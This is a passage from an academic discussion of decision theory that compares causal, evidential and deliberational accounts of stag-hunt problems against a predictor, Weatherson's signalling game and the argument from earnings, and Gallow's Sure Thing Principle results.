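She shifts credence towards whichever option is worth more than this and then recalculates. Skyrms describes rules of this kind as seeking the good. He adapted one of them from a function that John Nash had used to prove that games have equilibria. Call an option's gain the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The Nash rule is then:

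new s = (k · s + gain of stag) / (k + gain of stag + gain of hare)

A larger k makes the agent more cautious, so that she moves in smaller steps. With k = 1, an agent who starts at 0.8 reasons as follows:

- Stag is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and hare is worth 3.
- The status quo is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.16, so stag has a gain of 0.04 and hare has none.
- Her new credence is (0.8 + 0.04) / 1.04, or about 0.81.

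An agent who starts at 0.7 moves the other way:

- Stag is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and hare is worth 3.
- The status quo is 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.86, so hare has a gain of 0.14 and stag has none.
- Her new credence is 0.7 / 1.14, or about 0.61.

Both then repeat the calculation with their new credences:

| Round | Starting at 0.8 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.614 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.460 |
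| 3 | 0.824 | 0.300 |

The first agent approaches certainty that she will hunt stag, and the second that she will take the hare. The second moves faster because hare's lead over stag can grow to 3, whereas stag's lead can never exceed 1. An agent who starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, since the two options are then worth the same, but any slight change sends her towards certainty in one option or the other. Death in Damascus also has a resting point in the middle, but the man moves towards it, and so towards indecision, wherever he starts.

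Other rules that seek the good change the speed of deliberation but not its direction. Skyrms also considered a rule that multiplies the credence in each option by that option's value divided by the value of the status quo. This rule moves the first agent to 0.81, much as before, but the second only to 0.69.

Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, asks why it is reasonable for the agent to become slightly more confident that she will hunt stag when she finds out that stag looks better. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, bases this step on assumptions about motivation. Learning that an option beats the status quo makes her more motivated to take it, her present motives indicate what her motives will be when she has finished deliberating, and she is likely to act on those later motives. These assumptions are plausible for an ordinary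 person who takes time to decide, but they would not apply to someone who makes up her mind in a single step.

Joyce is less sure about how the agent's new opinion of her own act should affect her other beliefs. She could keep fixed the probability of each state of the world given each act, or the probability of each act given each state. His example is Egan's Murder Lesion, in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a rival and also makes them miss. With Joyce's numbers, the agent ends up with a 60% credence that she will shoot if she uses the first method, and 40% if she uses the second. In the stag hunt, both methods move an agent in the same direction, because on both a stag forecast becomes more likely whenever hunting stag becomes more likely.

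### How many starting points lead to each option

With a perfect predictor, the tipping credence separates the quarter of possible starting credences that lead to stag from the three quarters that lead to hare. In the Nice Demon, deliberation leads to B from any starting credence in B above 1/3.

If the predictor makes mistakes, the agent's credence in a stag forecast is q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). Setting q equal to the tipping credence and solving for s gives the dividing line for a predictor that does better than chance and is equally accurate about both options:

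s* = 1/2 + (q* − 1/2) / (2p − 1)

| Accuracy | Stag needs a starting credence above | Share of starting credences leading to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| 90% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| 80% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 75% | no credence is high enough | none |

Whenever q* is above one half, s* is too. Agents therefore always reach the risk-dominant option from more starting points than the other option, and its share of starting points grows as the predictor becomes less accurate. An agent who starts evenly undecided always ends up choosing it.

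The larger range of starting credences that lead to hare doesn't count in favour of choosing it. The range would help an outsider predict what agents will do if their starting credences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but there is no particular reason to expect that. An agent who starts at 0.9 gains nothing by learning that most other starting points lead to hare. She also gets no payoffs while deliberating that could correct her, whereas she would if she were learning by trial and error over many hunts.

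### The case for letting the starting point count

Egan objects that CDT requires people to act on their initial opinions even when deciding to do so would change those opinions. Joyce defends the theory by replying that CDT specifies only how an agent should evaluate her options at a given moment. Before she acts on an evaluation, it must also take account of all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do. And it must be consistent with her being confident that she will choose the best option.

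Under these conditions, the agent who starts at 0.7 cannot act straight away. She rates hare above stag while thinking it 70% likely that she will hunt stag, so she has to keep deliberating. She meets both conditions by the time she is sure she will hunt hare. An agent who starts at 0.8 meets them when she is sure she will hunt stag. Neither has ignored evidence or chosen the option she thinks is worse. By Joyce's standards both have chosen rationally, although the first gets 3 and the second gets 4.

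Under the conditions, deliberation in Murder Lesion leads people from different starting points to a state in which both options are equally good, so the starting point has no influence. In a coordination game, it still does. Someone who accepts Joyce's answer to Egan has no further principle for objecting when an agent in the Nice Demon settles on A.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt allows verdicts to vary even more. Joyce had argued in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that agents must use all the free information that deliberation provides. Armendt regards this requirement as an addition to CDT and thinks the theory works without it. At each moment, CDT recommends whichever option is best by the agent's current beliefs, and if she runs out of time, she should act on that recommendation. He compares the theory to an adviser, who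 can reasonably change his advice as relevant news comes in, though he would be useless if he wavered for no reason.

In unstable problems such as Death in Damascus, this means that an agent who stops deliberating early may choose differently from one who stops a little later. In the stag hunt it makes almost no difference, because whichever option looks better at the start looks better throughout. Armendt and Joyce therefore agree about every starting credence except exactly 0.75, where the options are tied. Armendt's practical advice to just pick in unstable problems doesn't carry over to the stag hunt, because it relies on deliberation ending in a tie.

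The starting credence also has a more direct justification if it rests on good evidence. An agent who has made cautious choices for years, and knows that the predictor studied her record, has reason to think that the predictor forecast hare. Under that forecast, hunting stag would get her nothing. According to CDT, she should choose what would do best given the forecast the predictor probably made, and her opinion of herself is some of her best evidence about that forecast.

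But the predictor forecasts what she finally chooses, not what she first expected to choose. Her record is evidence about the forecast only because it is evidence about her final choice. If the predictor is perfect and she hunts stag despite expecting not to, the predictor will have forecast stag, and she gets 4.

### Weirich's objection

Paul Weirich holds in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that B is the only rational choice in the Nice Demon, even though A is also ratifiable. He argues against Harper's rule of choosing the ratifiable option with the highest U, which he interprets as applying at the last moment of deliberation. If the agent is confident at that moment that she will choose A, the rule selects A. Weirich objects that the expected payoffs she calculated are out of date as soon as she decides, because her decision is evidence about the forecast. He thinks she should compare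 ratifiable options by evaluating each with the information she would have after choosing it.

This is a good objection to acting on the first calculation. It is weaker against Skyrms's process, which ends only when the agent is sure of her choice. If she has become sure of A, her figures are up to date, and they are 1 for A and 0 for B. To rule out A, Weirich needs to compare what A yields if she chooses A with what B yields if she chooses B, a comparison that causal theorists find hard to justify.

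Weirich does more than Arntzenius to justify it. He thinks a choice should have good consequences in the agent's situation and also be part of a life that goes well as a whole. The first goal has priority, so an agent may not choose an option if, in the situation that goes with choosing it, another would do better, unless pursuing the improvement would eventually lead back to where she began. This is why an agent who follows his rule takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When several options pass this test, the second goal decides between them. To apply it, Weirich starts at a point before the agent was disposed to choose either option and asks how things would go if she acquired each disposition and acted on it. B then leads to 2 and A leads to 1. In a stag hunt with a perfect predictor, the same method selects stag.

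A causal theorist can reply that nobody chooses from that earlier point. The agent already has a disposition, the predictor has already responded to it, and she can't go back and acquire a different one. Weirich also limits his claim by assuming that thought is instantaneous, and he allows that choosing A may be plausible for people whose thinking takes time. This matters for Joyce too, who describes talk of deliberation as a crutch and thinks that what counts is being in equilibrium. But an agent can be in equilibrium when she is sure of stag, sure of hare, or undecided at 0.75. If no real process of deliberation led her to one of these states, her starting point can't select among them, and Joyce's conditions alone would permit either choice.

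### When the only ratifiable option is a bad one

Where deliberation starts can lead to a much worse result than missing out on a stag. Schwarz describes a nearly perfect predictor who fills a black box and a white box. An agent may open one of them. If the predictor expected her to open the black box, it put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white box. If it expected her to open the white box, it put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black box. Neither choice is ratifiable, since each indicates that the other box holds more. Schwarz then adds the option of opening neither box and receiving one cent. If the predictor expected her to open neither, it left both boxes empty.

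| | Forecast: black | Forecast: white | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open black** | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Open white** | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| **Open neither** | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

Opening neither box is now the only ratifiable option, but it would be absurd to call it the only rational one, because anyone who opens a box can be practically sure of getting at least a dollar. Schwarz credits the general point to Skyrms, who made it with a similar case in 1984. The fact that an option is best once chosen is therefore not enough to recommend it, so it is a weak defence of choosing hare or the Nice Demon's A.

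Skyrms's process avoids the bad result from almost any starting point. If the predictor is perfect, opening neither box looks best only to an agent who is already about 99.999% sure that she will open neither. From most other starting points she reaches an equilibrium where she is undecided between the boxes but leans heavily towards the white one. She then gives herself about a one in a thousand chance of opening the black box and expects roughly $999 from either. Schwarz admits that the starting points that lead to one cent are implausible, but he notes that in other problems even an agent who starts out indifferent can reach the worse equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, an agent who starts at 0.5 ends with 3 when she could have had 4.

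Schwarz considers an alternative that counts states of indecision as options. The agent should adopt the ratifiable state with the highest expected payoff on the supposition that she adopts it. This gives $999 in the boxes case and stag in the stag hunt. Because the agent can move straight to the best equilibrium, it doesn't matter where she starts. He calls this looking and leaping, and agents who do it generally get more. But no new evidence prompts the leap. An agent at 0.7 who leaps to stag takes an option she currently values at 2.8 over one she values at 3.

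His example also counts against Weirich's rule, under which the agent should open the black box. Both boxes pass Weirich's first test, because switching away from either one leads back to it, and if the predictor is right, the black box pays $2 and the white box $1. But an agent who is about to open the black box is almost certain that the white one contains a million dollars. Schwarz thinks that ignoring this is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The objection doesn't apply to Weirich's verdict on the Nice Demon, where someone who has decided on B has no reason to wish she were choosing A.

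### Where a starting credence could come from

If the starting credence determines what it is rational to do, an agent needs a reason to have one credence rather than another. Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, in Isaac Levi's phrase, so that nobody can have a credence of, say, 70% that she will do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think this claim is partly right, although they trace some of the dispute to terminology. If the strict version is right, an agent facing a perfect predictor has no credence in a stag forecast either, since it would have to equal her credence that she will choose stag. Skyrms's process then has no starting point, and she has to decide by a rule that doesn't use q.

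She might look instead at what people like her have done. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, the agent starts with a credence of 28% that she will shoot, derived from how often people with and without the lesion shoot. In the pooled experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues, 60% of subjects chose stag in the first round of the game with these payoffs. They were playing against other people, but suppose the figure were the same with a predictor. An agent who started from 0.6 would become certain, through deliberation, that she will take the hare, although her evidence was that most people like her hunt stag. Either those people didn't deliberate in Skyrms's way or they started from different credences, and either way the 60% is a doubtful guide to where she should start.

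Spreading her credence evenly over the options has a different problem, because the result depends on how she counts them. With two options, she starts at 0.5 for stag and ends up hunting hare. But suppose she could take any of four paths to the stag, all with the same payoffs, and the predictor forecasts only whether she will hunt stag or hare. An even spread over the five options then gives stag a total of 0.8, and she ends up hunting stag.

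Joyce (2007) gives a more radical answer in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, arguing that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions". An agent can create evidence for her beliefs about what she is about to do, he says, because those beliefs are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. He uses this to defend two-boxing, where it doesn't matter which belief she adopts because taking both boxes pays more under either forecast. In a stag hunt her choice of belief matters a great deal, because she could start at 0.9 and feel justified in hunting stag. But a credence that she adopted at will is no evidence about a forecast made yesterday, and if she adopted it because stag pays 4 and hare pays 3, she used the payoff-dominance rule to decide before she began deliberating.

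## The coins-and-signals game: which rule earns more

People who hunt stag against a nearly perfect predictor average almost 4, while people who take the hare get 3. Many evidentialists think such a difference in earnings settles how to choose. David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers still call this the "why ain'cha rich" argument. In a careful 2012 version, which Weatherson quotes, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that one-boxers predictably average more than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

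*When to take one box, when to take two* reports that 57 years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, so a neutral test would be useful. Weatherson argues that comparing earnings can't be that test. His evidence is a game in which people who follow EDT or the payoff-dominance rule end up poorer than people who follow the risk-dominance rule.

### Good choices and good opportunities

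Causal theorists usually reply that one-boxers are rich because of their opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), illustrates this with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only that box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer but leaves $1,000 behind every month, and Green could not do any better. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, except that the predictor can detect some neural property of theirs instead of eye colour.

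On this view, earnings reflect rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose that a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and that people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. The coin treats both groups alike, so only their choices can explain the gap. Ahmed (2019) argues in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* that people cannot appeal to opportunities in this way if they accept the usual account of Frankfurt cases, which are thought experiments about agents who supposedly could not have acted otherwise.

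The appeal to unequal opportunities is a weaker defense for a causal theorist in the stag hunt than in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers with the same forecast, whichever it is, but hare hunters do better than stag hunters only when the forecast is hare. Unequal opportunities may explain why stag hunters are richer, but they don't show that hare was the better choice.

### The game

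Weatherson's example is a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other must infer from what the first player does. It has three stages:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent but not to the predictor.
2. The agent publicly chooses Up or Down.
3. The predictor guesses how the coin landed, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The agent's payoffs are:

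| Coin and choice | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Before the toss, the predictor also forecasts the agent's plan, meaning what she will do on heads and on tails. The forecast is almost certain to be right, and her choice has no influence on it. But her choice can influence its guess about the coin, because the predictor uses its forecast to interpret what she does. If it expected her to do the same thing on heads and tails, it can't infer anything about the coin from her choice, so it guesses at random, even if she does the opposite of what it expected.

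On heads, any theory will tell the agent to choose Up, which pays at least 40 when Down pays nothing. The predictor can foresee that much. On tails there are four possibilities:

- The predictor forecast Up and she chooses Up. It guesses at random, so she can expect the average of 40 and 28, which is 34.
- The predictor forecast Up and she chooses Down. It is surprised and guesses at random, so she can expect the average of 0 and 44, which is 22.
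- The predictor forecast Down and she chooses Up. It expected Up only on heads, so it wrongly guesses heads and she gets 40.
- The predictor forecast Down and she chooses Down. It correctly guesses tails and she gets 44.

| On tails | Forecast: Up | Forecast: Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 34 | 40 |
| **Down** | 22 | 44 |

This is a stag hunt in which Down is the stag. Down pays more when correctly forecast (44 against 34), but Up has the larger row sum (74 against 66). The margins are 4 for Down and 12 for Up, so the tipping credence is 12/16, or 3/4, as with the original payoffs. EDT selects Down if the predictor is accurate enough, as do the payoff-dominance rule and Arntzenius's causal theory. Gallow's theory, which compares the margins, selects Up.

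### How the richer payoff leads to lower earnings

An evidentialist who chooses Up on heads and Down on tails reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads, because the predictor correctly guesses heads, and 44 on tails, for an average of 42. An agent who follows Gallow's theory chooses Up either way, so the predictor has to guess at random. On heads she is equally likely to get 40 or 400, for an expected payoff of 220, and on tails her expected payoff is 34. Her average is 127.

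The evidentialist therefore gains 10 on tails by choosing Down, but loses 180 on heads because she would choose Down on tails. In a plain stag hunt with a nearly perfect predictor, followers of the payoff-dominance rule are sure to earn more on average. This is no longer guaranteed when a forecast of their choice in one situation affects their payoffs in another.

Weatherson does not take this as a reason to adopt Gallow's theory, whose followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and earn less there. Even in Weatherson's own game, the theory's advantage is something of a coincidence. If x replaces the payoff of 400, the agent who always chooses Up averages (40 + x + 40 + 28)/4, or (108 + x)/4, while the evidentialist still averages 42. The two averages are equal when x is 60.

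| Value of x | Always Up (Gallow) | Up on heads, Down on tails (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 127 | 42 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 32 | 42 |

Neither theory changes its advice as x falls. Both recommend Up on heads as long as x is positive, and they disagree only on tails, where x doesn't appear in the table. An agent who has seen tails knows that she can't get x, but the size of x determines which theory's followers earn more.

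Things look different if the agent can commit herself to a plan before the toss and the predictor foresees the commitment. Plans that include Down on heads do worse under every forecast, which leaves two. With x at 400, their average payoffs are:

| | Forecast: always Up | Forecast: Up on heads, Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Up** | 127 | 40 |
| **Up on heads, Down on tails** | 121 | 42 |

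Both rules now favour always choosing Up (127 against 42, and 167 against 163). An evidentialist would pay up to 85 before the toss to commit herself to Up, even though she would otherwise choose Down after seeing tails. The risk-dominance rule recommends the same choice before and after the toss for every positive x, because changing x alters both payoffs in the first column equally. When x is 20, however, this consistency leaves players who follow the rule with 32, when they could have averaged 42.

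### Wells's case and Ahmed's reply

Causal theorists had already tried to turn the argument from earnings against EDT. Arntzenius imagined a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Before each game, a bettor must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. EDT then always recommends betting on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and costs less if she loses. Someone who always follows this advice loses 70 cents a game on average. Ahmed and Price, among others, objected that this average mixes people told they will win with people told they will lose, and that Red Sox bettors do better within each group. Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument fails.

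Wells's own case adds a predictor and a light to the box with the cheque or invoice. After the coin determines the contents, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box. It turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay. Otherwise it tosses another coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without seeing it.

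Whatever the box contains, taking it for free is $3,000 better than paying for it. A causalist therefore keeps her money throughout and gains $1,000 on average. An evidentialist would pay for the box if she saw the light. Suppose that the predictor is perfect:

- If the light is on, paying is a sure sign of the cheque and so of a $3,000 gain. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and has an expected payoff of about $2,667.
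- If the light is off, paying has an expected payoff of about −$3,667, and taking the box for free is a sure sign of a $4,000 loss.

Before looking, the evidentialist prefers to take the box for free, but she can foresee that the light would change her mind. She pays the $2,000 fee to avoid this, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Since a fair coin determined the contents for both agents, Wells blames EDT for the difference. A defender of EDT might answer that her only problem was being unable to commit to a later choice. Wells points out that the causalist couldn't commit either, so this can't explain why only the evidentialist did badly.

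Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not presented a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed draws four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. As Weatherson explains the complaint, the evidentialist expects to use EDT at the second stage and the causalist expects to use CDT, so they have different evidence about a later choice that matters to the decision about the fee. Isaacs and Levinstein agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that the two agents don't face the same decision problem.

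Weatherson doubts that the complaint is fair. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows that she will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, while an agent who knows that she will take one expects a million. If such differences in belief make it unfair to compare earnings, the argument fails in the case evidentialists devised it for. He adds that his own game doesn't depend on differences in belief, because on tails every agent believes that she would have chosen Up on heads and that the predictor knew this.

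That last claim is too strong if the agents know which theory they follow. The evidentialist will think the predictor expected Down on tails, and Gallow's follower will think it expected Up. These beliefs don't explain their choices, since neither theory uses the agent's credence about the forecast, but they do mean that the two situations differ. The evidentialist could also complain that she never had a chance of getting 400, because the predictor was always going to infer that the coin had landed heads. But this is the appeal to opportunities again, and she can't rely on it here while rejecting it when two-boxers use it.

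Isaacs and Levinstein give their own case, without a predictor, in which people who follow EDT earn less. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with a probability of 90% on tails and 10% on heads, and they erase his memory in between. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too, and he is certain that he will always make the same choice. Paying can't change the coin, but it makes a red light weaker evidence of tails, because he may have caused the light himself by paying in the first round. In a version that avoids most disputes about how he should update his beliefs, his credence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying, although people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.

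### What remains of the argument from earnings

None of this refutes EDT. An evidentialist can still recommend stag for its higher expected payoff. But she can't cite the wealth of EDT's followers as independent support, because she would then have to reject EDT when its followers earned less. Someone who defends the payoff-dominance rule by its earnings has the same difficulty. She could count earnings only from choices that stand alone, but if earnings justify a rule, it is hard to see why earnings on heads shouldn't count.

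Weatherson traces the trouble to EDT and Gallow's theory both being consequentialist, in a sense associated with Peter Hammond. On both theories, the merit of a choice depends only on what can still follow from it. But the average earnings of a theory's followers also depend on situations the agent has already left behind. Weatherson hasn't proved that no consequentialist theory can use the argument, though he thinks his example makes this more likely.

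He leaves open whether defenders of theories that evaluate whole policies may use it. Under one such theory, cohesive decision theory, people should roughly do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do before anyone made a prediction. In the coins-and-signals game, the theory's followers choose Up on tails if x is above 60 and Down if it is below, so they always get the larger average. They have to take account of a payoff they know they can no longer get, but that is a fairly small drawback here, because Up and Down are both ratifiable and x only determines which one they choose. In Newcomb's problem, followers of the same theory take one box, which is not ratifiable. Weatherson's own doubts about policy-based theories concern cases in which a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

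### Scoring a theory by imposing it on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander measures a theory by the expected utility people would have if a policy-maker made everyone follow it, perhaps through education. In Newcomb's problem, this depends on how much the new theory would change the forecasts. Suppose that imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast by Δ. If followers of EDT take one box, CDT does better only when Δ is less than the small sum divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts.

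Sjölander considers only single choices between two options by agents who act independently, so the analysis doesn't cover Weatherson's game. If the forecasts followed whichever theory the policy-maker imposed, the measure would give the same averages of 127 and 42, and the ranking would still depend on x. The measure would help the policy-maker decide which theory to teach, but it wouldn't explain why an agent who has seen tails should care about x.

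The measure does apply to the plain stag hunt. Imposing the risk-dominance rule gives everyone 3. Imposing the payoff-dominance rule gives an average of 4f, where f is the resulting probability of a stag forecast, so the average is higher than 3 if f is above 3/4. A predictor that detects the new rule would bring f close to 1. But if the predictor relied on age and education, and had learned from a population that took the hare, f could stay close to 0, and most of the new stag hunters would get nothing.

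## A bonus the agent cannot affect: may a theory leave the choice open?

Suppose the predictor in the 4, 0, 3, 3 stag hunt gives the agent a bonus of 2 whenever it forecasts hare. She keeps the bonus whichever option she then chooses, so both payoffs in the second column go up by 2.

| | Forecast: stag | Forecast: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 2 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 5 |

Her choice makes the same difference as before. Stag still yields 1 more than hare after a stag forecast, and hare still yields 3 more than stag after a hare forecast. The tipping credence is still 3/4, and an agent who deliberates by Skyrms's Nash rule goes through the same credences. The row sums rise from 4 to 6 for stag and from 6 to 8 for hare, so the risk-dominance rule still selects hare.

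EDT and the payoff-dominance rule selected stag before the bonus and select hare after it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, EDT now values stag at 3.98 and hare at 4.98, while the payoff-dominance rule compares 4 for stag with 5 for hare. A bonus of x for a hare forecast adds (1 − p)x to the value EDT gives stag and px to the value it gives hare. At this accuracy, EDT selects hare for any bonus above about 0.98. A bonus for stag forecasts would favor stag instead, so whoever sets the bonuses can make either option payoff-dominant.

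### Should the bonus count?

Causal theorists think the switch is a mistake because the predictor has already awarded the bonus or not by the time the agent chooses, so taking the hare does nothing to get it for her. Arntzenius's well-informed friend would give her the same advice with or without a bonus. An agent who switches to hare because of the bonus is managing the news, a charge that *Tournament Decision Theory* traces to David Lewis.

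An evidentialist will answer that people who take the hare nearly always end up with 5, and that she sees no reason to leave out part of that sum because she didn't cause it. She already accepts something very similar in Newcomb's problem. In the version in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, the million is already in her bank account if the predictor expected her to refuse an offer of $1,000. She can't affect this bonus, yet EDT recommends refusing the offer. Taking the hare is easier to accept than refusing the offer, since hare isn't the worse option under both forecasts.

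The bonus is more awkward for causal theorists who use the payoff-dominance rule. They let a bonus of 2 decide the stag hunt, though they ignore a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. They can reply that the bonus matters only once both options are found to be ratifiable. But the bonus does not affect whether either option is ratifiable, and it is hard to see why it should then decide between them.

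### A plan the agent will not carry out

The risk-dominance rule handles the bonus well, but Weatherson argues in *Indecisive Decision Theory* that no rule of this sort can be right. In the abstract of his talk, he claims that in problems much like stag hunts, a theory can't systematically pick one of two ratifiable options without violating some basic principles of dynamic coherence, which govern how an agent's choices at different times fit together. He concludes that both options are permissible and that the correct theory is "indecisive", meaning that in some problems it implies neither that one option is best nor that several are tied.

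Schwarz discusses one principle of coherence over time, that an agent who can rationally choose a plan can rationally carry it out. Selection rules can conflict with this principle. Gallow's paper includes a lemma that generalises an argument of Weatherson's, and spreading the lemma's construction over two days produces such a conflict.

This case modifies the earlier variant in which an official has already decided whether to hold the hunt. The agent now gets 10 if there is no hunt, and she learns the decision only tomorrow. Today she plans what to do if there is a hunt. As before, the predictor is perfect, and the official decided to hold the hunt for 90% of the people who choose stag and 10% of those who choose hare.

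- **EDT:** A plan to hunt stag has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. A plan to take the hare has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3, so EDT favours hare. If the official then announces a hunt, EDT compares 4 with 3 and favours stag.
- **Comparing margins:** The expected margins today are still 0.9 for stag and 0.3 for hare, so Gallow's theory and Wedgwood's favour stag. After the announcement the margins are 1 and 3, and both theories favour hare.

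| | Plan made today | Choice if there is a hunt |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, Arntzenius | hare | stag |
| Gallow, Wedgwood | stag | hare |
| Permissive view | either | either |

When a hunt is announced, the agent learns only that her choice will matter, yet all four theories then require her to abandon the plan she made. An evidentialist can foresee this, and she would give up as much as 4.7 today to commit herself to hare if the official and the predictor would foresee the commitment. On the permissive view, both options are ratifiable on both days, so the agent can keep to whichever plan she makes.

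Orthodox CDT also avoids the reversal. An agent who thinks today that she is 30% likely to hunt stag should plan to hunt it. The announcement then raises her credence to about 79%, which is above 3/4, so she should stick to her plan. But an agent who started at 20% should plan to take the hare, so the payoffs don't determine which option the theory recommends.

Those who favour a selection rule can reply in several ways. The evidentialist can say that the announcement is relevant because the agent now knows she has missed the 10, so taking the hare can no longer be evidence that she got it. A follower of Gallow can say that once a hunt is certain, stag no longer has the advantage of making it more likely that the choice matters. Both could also deny that a plan is available to someone who knows she will abandon it. The principle itself is open to dispute, since Schwarz finds that an attractive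 form of CDT violates it in a variant of Newcomb's problem involving a coin and a later bet. The two-day case shows a drawback of the selection rules but doesn't refute them.

### What the sure-thing principle rules out

Gallow's lemma also explains why the bonus and the two-day case cause trouble for different rules. It relies on a weak form of the Sure Thing Principle, which lets the agent set aside a possibility beyond her control only if both options would then have the same outcome. Gallow also assumes that she is neutral about risk, so that a 50% chance of $100 is as good to her as a certain $50. For a theory whose verdicts depend only on the payoffs and on the probability of each forecast given each choice, two kinds of change should then make no difference when the predictor is perfect:

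- adding the same amount to both payoffs under one forecast
- multiplying both payoffs under one forecast by the same positive number

The bonus is a change of the first kind, so it causes trouble for payoff dominance but not for risk dominance. Multiplying the payoffs under one forecast changes the margins, so it can also change the result of the risk-dominance rule. In the two-day case, the chance that there will be no hunt has both effects.

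Together, the two changes turn the original stag hunt into a problem in which stag and hare differ only in name:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 3 under a stag forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Divide by 3 under a hare forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent gets 1 for matching the forecast and 0 otherwise. A theory based only on the payoffs and conditional probabilities has no grounds there for ranking either option above the other. If the theory also includes the principle, it can't rank either option above the other in the original stag hunt. The same reduction works for every stag hunt with a perfect predictor, and for the Nice Demon.

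Gallow proves that calling the two options tied leads to a contradiction under the full Sure Thing Principle, which also lets the agent set aside possibilities where the outcomes differ but the options are equally rational. In Gallow's example, the agent does best by not matching the forecast, but the steps are the same when she wants to match it. Suppose that matching the forecast pays 1 and not matching it pays 0. Suppose also that there is a small probability δ, which her choice can't affect, that the forecast won't count, in which case stag pays 1 and hare pays 0.

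1. If the forecast doesn't count, stag is the more rational choice.
2. If it does count, the options are tied.
3. By the full principle, stag is therefore more rational overall.
4. But look at the expected payoffs. On the supposition that she chooses stag, they are 1 for stag and 0 for hare. On the supposition that she chooses hare, they are δ for stag and 1 − δ for hare.
5. Subtracting δ from the second pair and dividing by 1 − 2δ gives 0 and 1. This is the symmetric problem again, so the options are tied.

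Stag can't be both tied with hare and more rational than it, so Gallow argues that stable theories must give up the principle. A second theorem assumes only the weak principle and that agents may ignore an option that is worse than every other in a particularly strong sense. Its proof uses a three-option problem in which no option is ratifiable, so it bears less on stag hunts.

Gallow illustrates the instability of orthodox CDT, which keeps the principle, with a coordination case that has no predictor. Suppose only the interests of actual people count, and someone must choose which of two embryos to fertilise, knowing that either would develop into a person with a life worth living. Whichever she fertilises, the outcome will be better than if she had fertilised the other. If she expects to fertilise the one on the right, CDT forbids her to fertilise the one on the left, but permits it once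 she has done so. Gallow finds this unnatural. An agent who is 70% sure that she will hunt stag is in the same position, because CDT requires her to take the hare but would permit stag once she had chosen it.

### Permitted without being tied

The permissive view avoids Gallow's contradiction by rejecting the tie in the second step. Permitting both options isn't enough to avoid the contradiction. Gallow's sample theory counts an option as rational if the agent might choose it in some equilibrium of deliberation. This theory permits both stag and hare, but it also ranks all rational options as equal, so the proof applies to it.

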